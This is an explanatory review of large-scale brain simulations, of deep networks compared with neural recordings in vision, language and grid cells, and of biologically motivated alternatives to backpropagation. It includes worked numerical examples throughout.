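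The full model grew to about 4.2 million neurons. The Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024 without having simulated a whole mouse brain at this level of detail. A year later, Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) published the model's anatomy in a journal, in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, and Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) published its physiology in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*.

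### The Human Brain Project

Markram had meanwhile persuaded the European Commission to back a much larger project, the Human Brain Project, which began in October 2013 with a promise of €1 billion. According to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, it aimed to simulate the entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project, and several hundred more signed it later. They thought the project's approach was too narrow, particularly after its leaders dropped cognition research from the core programme, and wanted an independent review of how those leaders spent the money. They threatened to boycott the project if nothing changed. In 2015 a mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism, and the project replaced the three-person executive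 to which Markram belonged. The sociologist Mahfoud, who spent six months in Markram's laboratory, points out in *A postmortem of the Human Brain Project* (2026) that a project meant to unify Europe's neuroscientists had set them arguing about its governance and goals.

The dispute was partly about method. Many critics studied perception, memory or decisions, and doubted that a simulation built up from cells would explain these while so little was known about how circuits produce them. Futurism's *Oversold Science* reports a similar complaint from Anne Churchland, a neuroscientist then at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who said she could do her work with models of hundreds of thousands of neurons and did not see what 70 billion would add.

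The project turned towards shared data, brain atlases and computing tools, and ended in September 2023. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that it had received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. The project had not simulated a human brain, and so failed to keep its original promise. Even so, the Commission's panel of outside experts gave it a strongly positive assessment, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. EBRAINS is the research infrastructure that the project left behind, so it has an interest in the verdict, but the verdict is reasonable if one judges the project by the tools it produced.

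### Mouse cortex and human scale

By 2025, computers had improved enough that a brain's size was no longer the main obstacle to simulating it. In November of that year, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model had more than 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, spread over 86 regions according to the Allen Institute, and each neuron consisted of hundreds of compartments. One second of activity took 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that much smaller simulations with this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

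Arkhipov also noted that the model's synapses do not change with experience, that it has only crude sensory input, and that it leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits behave. He estimated that a model of a monkey brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same machine, but warned that reaching that size would not make the model complete or accurate.

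Simpler neurons allow larger networks. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated 32 areas of the macaque monkey's visual cortex with 4.13 million point neurons. A one-square-millimetre patch with natural densities of neurons and synapses represented each area, and the model ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics processors. They also tested a randomly wired network on up to 1,024 processors. For larger networks, they estimated the memory needed by having a few processors build their share of the network without running it. They concluded that JUPITER, a new supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex.

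*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with 100 trillion synapses, as many as in a human brain, on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Brain scans determined how many neurons each small region received and how densely the regions were connected, while a random number generator set the strengths of individual synapses.

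That choice also saved memory. A generator started from the same seed always produces the same numbers, so the program can recreate a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires and never has to store them. In a test covering under 1% of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22% of the usual amount. The method works only because the synapses never change, since the program would have to store any changes made by experience. Feng and colleagues left learning out because biologists know too little to set its parameters across a whole brain, not to save memory.

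| Model | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block of rat cortex (Blue Brain) | 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | many compartments | not given |
| Macaque visual areas | 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | point | about 15 times slower than life |
| Mouse cortex (Fugaku) | 2025 | over 9 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments | 32 times slower |
| Human brain (CerebroSim) | 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point, leaky integrate-and-fire | not given |

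Neuron count alone is a poor measure of a brain simulation. In 2012 a group from IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had already simulated 530 billion very simple neurons, several times as many as a person has, at about 1,500 times slower than real time. The recent models include more anatomical detail, but all three simulate a brain at rest. Feng and colleagues compared a normal state with an epileptic one, in which firing became clustered and less stable, and they acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals that brain scanners record. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex says in Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, but that this is different from simulating the brain.

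### Spaun

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo wanted a model made of spiking neurons that could also perform tasks. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) describes Spaun, which has 2.5 million neurons divided among simulated brain areas. Spaun receives images of 28 by 28 pixels and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. An "A" followed by a digit sets the task. Spaun can copy a handwritten digit, recognise it, learn which of three choices gives the most reward, repeat a list, count, answer questions about a list, and complete two kinds of pattern. A model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, routes information between the areas as each task requires.

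The group's method, the Neural Engineering Framework, calculates the weights of one connection at a time. Take a group of neurons that has to represent a quantity x between −1 and 1. The designers give each neuron a preferred direction, a gain and a bias, mostly at random, and these settle its firing rate aᵢ(x) for every value of x. Next they choose a function f that the connection to the following group should compute. They then look for a set of numbers dᵢ, called decoders, that minimise

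Σₓ ( f(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ(x) dᵢ )²

over a sample of values of x. This is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a line to scattered points, and a computer can solve it in one calculation. The weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next group is then

wᵢⱼ = αⱼ eⱼ dᵢ

where αⱼ is the receiving neuron's gain and eⱼ its preferred direction.

For example, suppose one neuron fires at a rate of 50(1 + x) and another at 50(1 − x). Decoders of 0.01 and −0.01 recover x exactly. A receiving neuron with a gain of 30 that prefers positive values gets weights of 0.3 and −0.3. When x is 0.4, the two neurons fire at rates of 70 and 30, so the receiving neuron's input is 21 − 9 = 12, which is 30 times 0.4. To make the next group represent 2x, the designers double both weights. A curved function such as x² needs more neurons whose responses bend at different points, and the fit is approximate. In Spaun,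 x is usually a long list of numbers that stands for an image, a digit or a movement, but the calculation is the same.

Least squares minimises an error, as gradient descent does, so Spaun has objectives too, but a designer sets a separate one for each connection. The problem of credit assignment, which would mean tracing a badly drawn digit back through the network to find which weights caused the error, therefore never arises. But the designers must already know a procedure for the task and which function each connection should compute. Few people could write such functions for recognising handwriting, and for this part the group took the features from a network trained on images.

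Spaun's designers supplied its method for remembering a list. Each digit and each position in the list has its own vector, or series of numbers. To store a two in third place, the model combines the vectors for "two" and "third place" through an operation called circular convolution and adds the result to a running total. To recall the third item, it approximately reverses the operation for "third place", which gives a noisy version of "two". The noise grows as the list gets longer. Spaun remembers the first and last items best, as people do. In a comparison with one experiment, 17 of 22 average human scores fell within the range of 40 simulated participants.

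Spaun recognised 94% of new handwritten digits, against about 98% for people. On pattern puzzles modelled on an intelligence test, it got 88% right after an adjustment for answer format, close to the human average of 89%. These were modest results by engineering standards, since ordinary networks in 2012 misread fewer than 1% of the same kind of digits. Spaun cannot learn an entirely new task, cannot move its eyes and can handle little beyond the digits 0 to 9. Its weights change in only one of its eight tasks, which involves choosing among three options.

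A commenter on The Brains Blog objected that Spaun offers no biologically plausible way of setting its weights. Eliasmith's paper addressed this, stating that a spike-based learning rule could find the weights and that the group used optimisation because it was more efficient. Engineers give much the same reason for using backpropagation.

### What a model without a task can explain

Eliasmith (2014) complained that large models such as the Human Brain Project's show no interesting behaviour, which makes them hard to compare with most of what is known about the brain. One reason is that measurements usually supply statistics, while abilities depend on particulars. If someone took LeCun's network for reading postal digits and shuffled the weights within each layer, the weights would have the same average and spread as before, but the network could no longer read. A simulated cortex whose synapses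 have realistic average strengths is in a similar position. It can have the right density of connections and the right rhythms, but it lacks the specific strengths that an animal acquires through evolution, growth and experience. (Modellers of the fly and the worm have complete wiring diagrams to start from, which helps.)

A model could acquire those strengths by learning, but that would need a reliable learning rule, a body or at least some realistic input, and a great deal of time. At 32 times slower than real time, simulating an hour of practice would occupy the whole of Fugaku for 32 hours. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that even a model of a single human hemisphere with simplified neurons needs about 200 core-hours to simulate ten seconds of activity, and for that reason it still calls for simpler descriptions alongside the detailed ones.

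The builders can fairly reply that they wanted to learn how tissue works, not to produce behaviour. For some questions, only a model without a task is useful. An image-recognition network does not represent calcium concentrations or potassium channels, so researchers cannot use it to study how a drug or a seizure affects a circuit. They can use a detailed model if it includes the relevant mechanism and somebody has measured its parameters. Markus Diesmann, who leads the work at Jülich, also expects large networks to do things that small ones cannot.

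This reply seems right about the block of rat cortex but less convincing for the Human Brain Project, whose promoters had promised treatments for mental disorders, which show up in thought and behaviour. A detailed model also has so many parameters that almost any of them could be the cause when it disagrees with a recording, and even when it agrees, the detail may have contributed nothing. A task helps researchers find out which details matter, because they can remove a feature and see whether performance drops. Without one, they have to choose which recordings count as a test, so Love's advice to name those findings in advance is especially important.

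These models had no training, so their lack of skill is little evidence of what a trained network with the same biological detail could do. It is evidence against the hope that ability would emerge once enough realistic parts were in place, and at least some funders of brain models have moved on from that hope. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on recordings that scientists will collect over five years, though doubts remain about whether it is feasible or would be of much use.

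## 2014–2022: Networks trained for tasks turn out to predict the brain

The detailed simulations of cortex were built from measurements of cells and could perform almost no tasks. In 2014 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead chose a network for its skill at recognising objects, then tested whether its units responded like neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. The network predicted those neurons' responses about twice as well as any earlier model the group tried. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, told The Transmitter that this similarity "so did not have to be", since one system is a computer program and the other a brain.

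The recordings came from the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Signals pass from V1, the first area, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. The activity of a population of IT cells reveals which object is in view even when its position, size and angle change.

### How to score a network against neurons

Researchers calculate neural predictivity for one neuron at a time. They average its firing rate for each image over many repetitions, then use most of the images, say 80%, to find the weighted sum of the units in one network layer that best matches those averages:

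r̂ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + c

Here r̂ is the predicted firing rate, the u's are the units' outputs, and the a's and c are the fitted numbers. The researchers keep the fit linear so that it can only reweight features the layer already contains. A more flexible fit could compute new features itself, and the network would get credit for them.

Researchers then predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Testing on images left out of the fit is essential because a layer may have more units than the experiment has images, in which case the weighted sum can match the responses it was fitted to perfectly without capturing anything about the neuron.

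No model can reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next. Researchers use repeated showings to estimate the noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect model would reach, and divide the model's correlation by it. If the predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.45 and the ceiling is 0.75, the network scores 0.45/0.75 = 0.60.

Some studies instead report explained variance, the square of the correlation. The same network then scores 0.45²/0.75² = 0.36, so "60% of the ceiling" and "36% of the explainable variance" can describe the same result.

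### Object recognition in monkeys

For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed a computer-generated object, such as a boat, chair or face, on an unrelated background. The objects varied widely in position, size and angle, because simple models can recognise objects that always appear in the same pose.

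The group then generated nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks, each defined by 57 settings such as the number of layers and the size of the patch each unit takes as input. They chose some networks at random, searched for others with high accuracy on the recognition task, and searched for a third set that predicted IT well. Accuracy and IT predictivity correlated at 0.55 among the random networks and at 0.78 among those from the accuracy search. The most accurate networks predicted IT as well as those selected for predicting it, although the accuracy search had used no neural data.

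Yamins and colleagues next built a larger network with four layers, selecting it for accuracy on a separate set of images with different objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.7 after division by the ceiling. The layer below predicted V4 best, explaining 51.7% of the variance, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier model. The V4 result is perhaps more surprising, since they had selected the network only for the accuracy of its final answers.

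Yamins and colleagues tested whether any good classifier would predict IT simply because IT cells prefer certain categories. They used an imaginary observer that knows the category of every image. This observer predicted IT significantly less well than the network did, and it barely predicted V4. They concluded that the match depends on both good performance and a layered architecture.

Gradient descent contributed little to this result. The computer drew the weights at random within limits, and the search adjusted those limits. The result is therefore evidence about the objective and the architecture, much as the reward-trained model of area 7a was, but it provides little evidence about how a brain learns.

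Networks that engineers had built for the ImageNet contest also did well. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) tested AlexNet and a successor by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus. Using 1,960 new images, they measured how well a classifier could identify an object's category from 80 recording sites in IT or from 80 units of a network. They added noise to the units to match the noise in the recordings. Zeiler and Fergus's network equalled IT on this test, while earlier models inspired by the visual system scored near chance.

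Both contest networks also predicted IT responses better than Yamins's network did, and about as well as recordings from V4 did. Across the IT sites, the two contest networks' prediction scores correlated at 0.96, but the scores of Zeiler and Fergus's network correlated at only 0.48 with V4's. The networks therefore probably captured different aspects of IT from those that V4 passes on. No network explained all the explainable variance, and Cadieu and colleagues left open whether the networks and the brain use similar mechanisms.

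### Brain-Score and CORnet-S

By 2018 the best ImageNet networks had far more layers than the ventral stream has areas, and it was no longer obvious that better networks were also more like brains. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced a public benchmark to test this. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that averages four scores. Two measure how well a network predicts neural responses in V4 and IT. The third measures whether it confuses the same objects in the same images as people do, based on choices by 1,472 people. The fourth concerns the timing of responses in monkeys' IT cells, which take longer to settle on the right category for some images than for others.

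ImageNet accuracy correlated with Brain-Score at 0.90 among networks below 70% accuracy, but showed no significant correlation with it among networks above 70%. PNASNet, the most accurate at 82.9%, ranked only 13th on Brain-Score. Kubilius and colleagues cautioned that differences in training recipes might explain this.

The same paper introduced CORnet-S, which has four blocks named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. Each of the last three sends its output back through itself two or four times before passing it on, so a 15-layer network can perform as many processing steps as a deeper one. CORnet-S reached 73.1% on ImageNet, more than other networks of similar depth, and the highest Brain-Score at the time, 0.471. Of the features the group varied, this recurrence mattered most for the brain scores. However, engineers could get the benefit of recurrence by adding layers instead, and several much deeper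 networks without it were more accurate.

CORnet-S learned from image labels by ordinary gradient descent, but brain data influenced its design. The group tried hundreds of architectures and stopped training when Brain-Score was highest, although accuracy rose to 74.4% a few passes through the data later. CORnet-S also had an advantage on the timing test, scoring 0.25 while networks without recurrence scored zero because their responses do not change over time. The test was one of four scores in the average, so this added about 0.06 to its total. Kubilius and colleagues report that CORnet-S remained among the top models even with that test excluded. Its shortcut connections came from engineers' residual networks, not from cortical anatomy.

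### Language

Vision was a favourable case because convolutional networks, unlike transformers, descend from models of the brain. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. Two sets came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and one from electrodes on the surface of the brain. They estimated the best score a model could be expected to reach from how well other people's recordings predicted one person's.

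The best model overall was the largest version of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word. Dividing its scores by the ceiling changes them greatly. The last two columns of the table are rough conversions from the published scores.

| Recordings | People | Ceiling | GPT-2, share of ceiling | GPT-2, raw correlation | Raw variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading short passages | 10 | 0.32 | close to 100% | about 0.32 | about 10% |
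| Electrodes, reading single sentences | 5 | 0.17 | close to 100% | about 0.17 | about 3% |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 5 | 0.20 | 32% | about 0.06 | under 1% |

"Nearly 100%" means that GPT-2 predicted a person's recordings about as well as other people's recordings would. Most of the signal remained unexplained. In monkey IT the ceiling is around 0.82, so a network that reaches the ceiling there has explained far more of the signal.

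Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar or whether one sentence implies another, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* supports this with electrode recordings from nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast, which showed signs that their brains predicted words before hearing them.

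The evidence for a shared objective is weaker than the headline scores make it seem. Schrimpf and colleagues used existing models, which differed in size and design as well as in skill, because retraining them all on different tasks would have taken too many resources. Untrained models also predicted the brain surprisingly well. GPT-2 with random weights averaged about 51% of the ceiling, while random word codes with the same number of dimensions stayed below 15%, so the architecture contributes a good deal. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another explanation, that next-word prediction forces a model to find many generally useful features of language, which predict the brain whether or not the brain shares the objective.

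Language models are also trained on far more text than any child hears. But *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* reports that they still predict brain responses after a developmentally realistic amount of training, so the difference in training data seems a less serious objection to comparing them with the brain.

### From a good match to a reason

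In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) explain how such matches might help researchers understand why the brain works as it does, a question neuroscientists ask less often than how it works. If a network optimised for one task develops a property of the brain, and networks optimised for other tasks do not, that task is a plausible reason for the property. Yamins and colleagues had reasoned similarly in 2014, describing IT as the product of evolution and development that selected for recognition performance.

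People are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces, and psychologists long took this as a sign that the brain treats faces in a special way. Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues found that networks trained to tell people apart had the same weakness. Networks trained to recognise objects did not, even if they had also learned to detect faces. A network trained to tell car models apart was worse with upside-down cars. The effect therefore seems to come from learning fine distinctions among things normally seen upright, and needs no mechanism specific to faces.

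A similar comparison in V4 suggests that the training objective partly explains the match. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared recordings from V1 and V4 with networks that had the same architecture but different training. In most of the trained networks, the layer that best predicted V4 was higher than the one that best predicted V1, as the anatomy would suggest. In an untrained network, and in those trained on a few tasks such as finding edges or solving jigsaws, the same layer best predicted both areas. The architecture alone therefore cannot explain the order of the layers.

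The match between layers and areas does not prove that the brain needs a hierarchy. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (2023), St-Yves, Allen and colleagues trained networks to predict fMRI responses in human V1 to V4 directly, without a recognition task. When each area had its own branch of the network, the branches predicted the areas' responses accurately without forming a hierarchy.

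Supporters of the wider approach call it neuroconnectionism and describe it as a research programme. They start from the belief that networks of simple units can explain cognition, then compare objectives, architectures, learning rules and training data to find which combination best accounts for the brain. Researchers can discard any one network without giving up the programme. That is reasonable for a young field, but it makes the programme as a whole hard to refute, so the evidence has to come from testing particular claims.

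### The dispute over grid cells

One such claim concerned grid cells, which are found in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Place cells in the hippocampus usually fire in only one or a few places. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help an animal keep track of its position by adding up its movements, a process called path integration.

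In 2018, two studies seemed to show that the lattice pattern of grid cells follows from the task of tracking position. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained recurrent networks to track position from speed and direction, and found units with repeating patterns of activity, though these were often square. A DeepMind group reported triangular patterns in a larger system in *Nature*. Neither study's loss function contained a term for lattices.

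Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the architecture, the function f, the form of gradient descent and the target outputs, and concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells before. Most networks learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few contained even one unit that qualified as a grid cell.

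Whether grid cells appeared depended mainly on how the programmers had encoded the target. None appeared when the network had to output coordinates, or when the targets were simulated place cells with a simple hump of activity around one spot. They appeared when each hump had a ring of negative values around it, which real place cells lack, and only for certain shapes and widths.

The reason is that training strengthens whichever spatial frequency is most prominent in the targets. Take one dimension, and a target whose central hump has height 1 and width 1, minus a surround of height ½ and width 2. The strength of a wave of frequency k in this target is proportional to

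e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²)

The first term comes from the hump and the second from the surround. The strength is 1 − 1 = 0 for a flat pattern (k = 0), about 0.47 at k = 1, and 0.14 at k = 2. Training therefore favours a wave with k close to 1, and the hidden units' activity repeats at regular intervals. Without the surround, only the first term remains, which is largest at k = 0, so the favoured pattern is flat and no lattice forms.

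Doubling both widths halves the favoured frequency, which doubles the spacing of the lattice. The spacing in the trained networks also grew with the width the programmer had chosen, so it was not a prediction about the brain. Real grid cells fall into groups whose spacings differ by a factor of about 1.4, but the networks almost always formed a single group. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells several firing fields of different sizes, as real ones have, the networks tracked position just as well, but the grid cells disappeared.

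This is strong evidence against the simple claim that path integration produces grid cells, especially because the search favoured the settings most likely to confirm it. Fiete had a stake in the question, as she had helped develop a rival model with hand-designed wiring. But that model had made correct predictions, such as that pairs of grid cells keep the same relationship across environments and during sleep, and the trained networks' supporters could not offer comparable new predictions.

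Path integration may still explain part of the pattern. According to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), networks trained only to encode position efficiently can form triangular lattices, but the axes of different cells' lattices do not line up until path integration is added. However, none of these networks has reproduced the mechanism in the hand-designed models, which relies on cells that respond to both position and direction. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concluded that animals' grid cells probably have a different origin from those of trained networks.

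Schaeffer and colleagues still expect task training to reveal what a whole population of cells has to represent. They do not expect it to reveal how individual cells divide up the work unless the task allows almost no alternatives, and tracking position evidently allows many.

### Does prediction show a shared mechanism?

An earlier study had found that grid-cell networks predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Yet the networks contained few grid cells, and those had the wrong spacings. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the networks scored well because of the linear fit used to predict the recordings. A layer whose activity varies in more independent ways gives the fit more signals to combine, and such layers did score higher across the networks they tested. They described this evidence as preliminary.

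Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues made a broader objection in 2022. They argued that a high score on a benchmark such as Brain-Score does not show that a network recognises objects the way people do, because different features of an image tend to occur together. Suppose a set of photographs contains smooth bananas and rough pineapples. A network unit that responds to texture will then match a neuron that responds to shape on nearly every picture. Testing on held-out photographs from the same set will not reveal the difference. That would require images that separate shape from texture, such as a picture of a rough banana.

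Neural networks often fail the controlled experiments that psychologists run. When a picture combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people usually see a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet tend to label it an elephant. Bowers and colleagues listed many such failures and recommended that researchers judge models by controlled experiments instead of by how well they predict data overall.

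In reply, James DiCarlo, Yamins and other defenders proposed adding the psychological experiments to the benchmarks, so that all models could be compared on the same tests. They also pointed out that the critics had no rival model that starts from an image and predicts neurons' responses equally well. Another group replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so a failed experiment counts against one network, not all of them. For example, networks retrained on pictures with scrambled textures rely much more on shape.

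In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo put a network through a harder test than predicting responses to held-out photographs. They used it to design unnatural images that it predicted would drive chosen V4 sites as strongly as possible, and many sites fired more than they had for any of the ordinary images. A model that had only learned coincidental patterns in photographs would probably not have produced this result, but the result does not show that the network computes its responses in the same way as V4.

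Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that much of the controversy is about what counts as progress in neuroscience. The 2014 networks were a large advance for someone who wants to predict or control neurons, but a single high score does little to explain why the brain is built as it is. The work on upside-down faces is more convincing on that question because it changed the task and kept the rest of the network the same.

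## 2014–2026: Attempts to train networks without backpropagation

Networks trained by backpropagation predicted activity in the cortex better than earlier models did, but neuroscientists knew of no way the cortex could run backpropagation. Researchers therefore looked for substitutes. Each one removes at least one feature that drew objections in the 1980s: a return path that copies the forward weights, separate signed errors, or a pause between a forward and a backward phase. Engineers also wanted a substitute because backpropagation uses a lot of memory and its layers cannot learn in parallel, since no layer can change its weights until the error arrives from the layers above.

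### Feedback through fixed random weights

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn without weight transport. They put fixed random numbers on the return path in place of the forward weights, and called the method feedback alignment. A hidden unit's error signal becomes

δᵢ = f′(sᵢ) Σⱼ bᵢⱼ δⱼ

where the b's are the random feedback weights. Nothing else in backpropagation changes.

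The two-weight chain used earlier had an input of 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.8, a target of 1 and a step size of 0.5. Its output was 0.4, the error −0.6 and the loss 0.18. With a feedback weight of 0.3, the hidden unit's error signal is −0.6 × 0.3 = −0.18 instead of −0.48, and w₁ rises to 0.59 instead of 0.74. The update to w₂ does not use the feedback weight, so w₂ still becomes 0.95. After one step, the loss falls to about 0.097, compared with 0.044 under backpropagation.

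With a feedback weight of −0.3, the signal has the wrong sign, so w₁ falls to 0.41 and the loss rises to about 0.186. If training continues, the loss rises much further and then recovers.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.186 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.372 |
| 8 | −0.57 | 0.93 | −0.54 | 1.178 |
| 10 | −1.01 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.435 |
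| 12 | −1.21 | −0.76 | 0.92 | 0.004 |

While the output is too low, the feedback weight keeps lowering w₁ until the hidden unit's activity turns negative. A negative activity can raise the output only if w₂ is also negative, and the ordinary update moves w₂ in that direction. By the tenth step, w₂ has the same sign as the feedback weight, so the feedback now changes w₁ in the right direction and the loss falls sharply. This happens even though the network never sends the value of w₂ to the feedback path.

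Something similar happens in larger networks. The feedback weights shape the hidden activity from which the forward weights above learn, so those forward weights drift towards the feedback weights. About half of the random feedback weights have the right sign from the start, so a large network usually avoids the long detour shown in the table. Recovery is not guaranteed. If the chain's hidden unit were a rectifier, its output would drop to zero at the fifth step and it would stop learning.

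Daniel Yamins says in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* that feedback alignment works better than one might expect, at least on simple problems. In deeper networks its updates are less accurate than backpropagation's, so training takes much more data. Feedback alignment also leaves two of Crick's difficulties unresolved, because signed errors still travel down a separate path after the forward phase.

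A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each hidden layer through that layer's own random weights, so the layers can all update in parallel.

### Targets in place of errors

Target propagation avoids sending signed errors along most of the backward path. Each layer instead receives a target, the activity it should have had, and changes its own weights to bring its activity closer to that target. Targets are ordinary activity levels, so cells need no special code for negative numbers. The network produces the targets through a second set of learned connections, which run from later layers to earlier ones and approximately undo the forward connections.

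In the chain, the forward connection multiplies by 0.8, so a perfect inverse multiplies by 1.25. The hidden unit should have been at 1.25 for the output to be 1, but it was at 0.5, so w₁ rises by 0.5 × 0.75 to 0.875. Together with the usual change to w₂, this cuts the loss to about 0.014.

Learned inverses are rarely perfect. Suppose the inverse multiplies by 1, and the output of 0.4 was already correct. The hidden unit's target would be 0.4, although its activity of 0.5 needed no change. Difference target propagation, from 2015, cancels this mistake:

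ĥₗ = hₗ + g(ĥₗ₊₁) − g(hₗ₊₁)

Here h is a layer's activity, ĥ its target and g the learned inverse. When the activity of the layer above matches its target, the last two terms cancel, so the lower layer's target equals its current activity, as in 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.5.

A further problem arises in networks that label pictures. The target for the top layer is the same for every picture of a dog, so it carries little information about what the layer below should have output for a particular picture. Difference target propagation avoids this by calculating the lower layer's target with a gradient, as backpropagation would.

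### The 2018 test

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, gave these methods their first demanding test. They removed the last use of backpropagation from difference target propagation and compared several versions with feedback alignment and backpropagation on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. They also ran all the methods on networks without shared weights, because weight sharing is biologically unrealistic. This lowered every score, including backpropagation's, but allowed a fairer comparison of methods a brain might use.

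Many of the methods did well on handwritten digits but fell well behind backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Bartunov and colleagues concluded that none could train large networks on ImageNet effectively. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, feedback alignment got about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. Bartunov's team included Lillicrap, who had introduced feedback alignment, and Hinton, who had long hoped to find a brain-like version of backpropagation. Both had reason to want a better result, which makes the negative one more credible. But the methods were very sensitive to their settings, so some of the gap may reflect how well each one was tuned.

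Bartunov and colleagues argued that ImageNet scores are relevant to how brains learn, even though a brain also has evolved structure and several kinds of plasticity. They reasoned that people learn complicated tasks that have little to do with their evolution, so the brain seems to have a powerful general way of learning, and a rule too weak for hard tasks is a poor candidate for it. They accepted that the missing ingredient might be something other than the learning rule.

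### Feedback weights that learn to match

A year later, other researchers showed that a network can do without weight transport and lose almost no accuracy by letting its feedback weights learn. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) describes the two main methods.

The weight mirror uses noise to estimate forward weights. Suppose the hidden unit in the chain jitters up and down by 0.1. The output then jitters by 0.08, in step with it. The average product of the two is 0.008, and dividing by the variance of the noise, 0.01, gives 0.8, which is w₂. A feedback connection joins the same two units, so it can learn w₂ from the signals at its own ends.

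The Kolen–Pollack method changes the feedback weight and the forward weight by the same amount at every step, and also shrinks both slightly. The identical changes don't affect the difference between the weights, and the shrinking reduces it toward zero. If the weights start 0.5 apart and shrink by 10% per step, they are about 0.06 apart after twenty steps. The shared change is the hidden unit's activity times the output's error, both of which are available where the two cells meet.

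On ImageNet, the weight mirror reached 69.8% accuracy with an 18-layer ResNet and 76.6% with a 50-layer one, compared with 69.9% and 77.1% for backpropagation. A newer method, product feedback alignment, sends the error through two sets of weights whose product comes to match the forward weights. It came within 0.4 points of backpropagation on the 18-layer network. Weight transport alone is therefore no longer a strong reason to think a brain could not do something like backpropagation.

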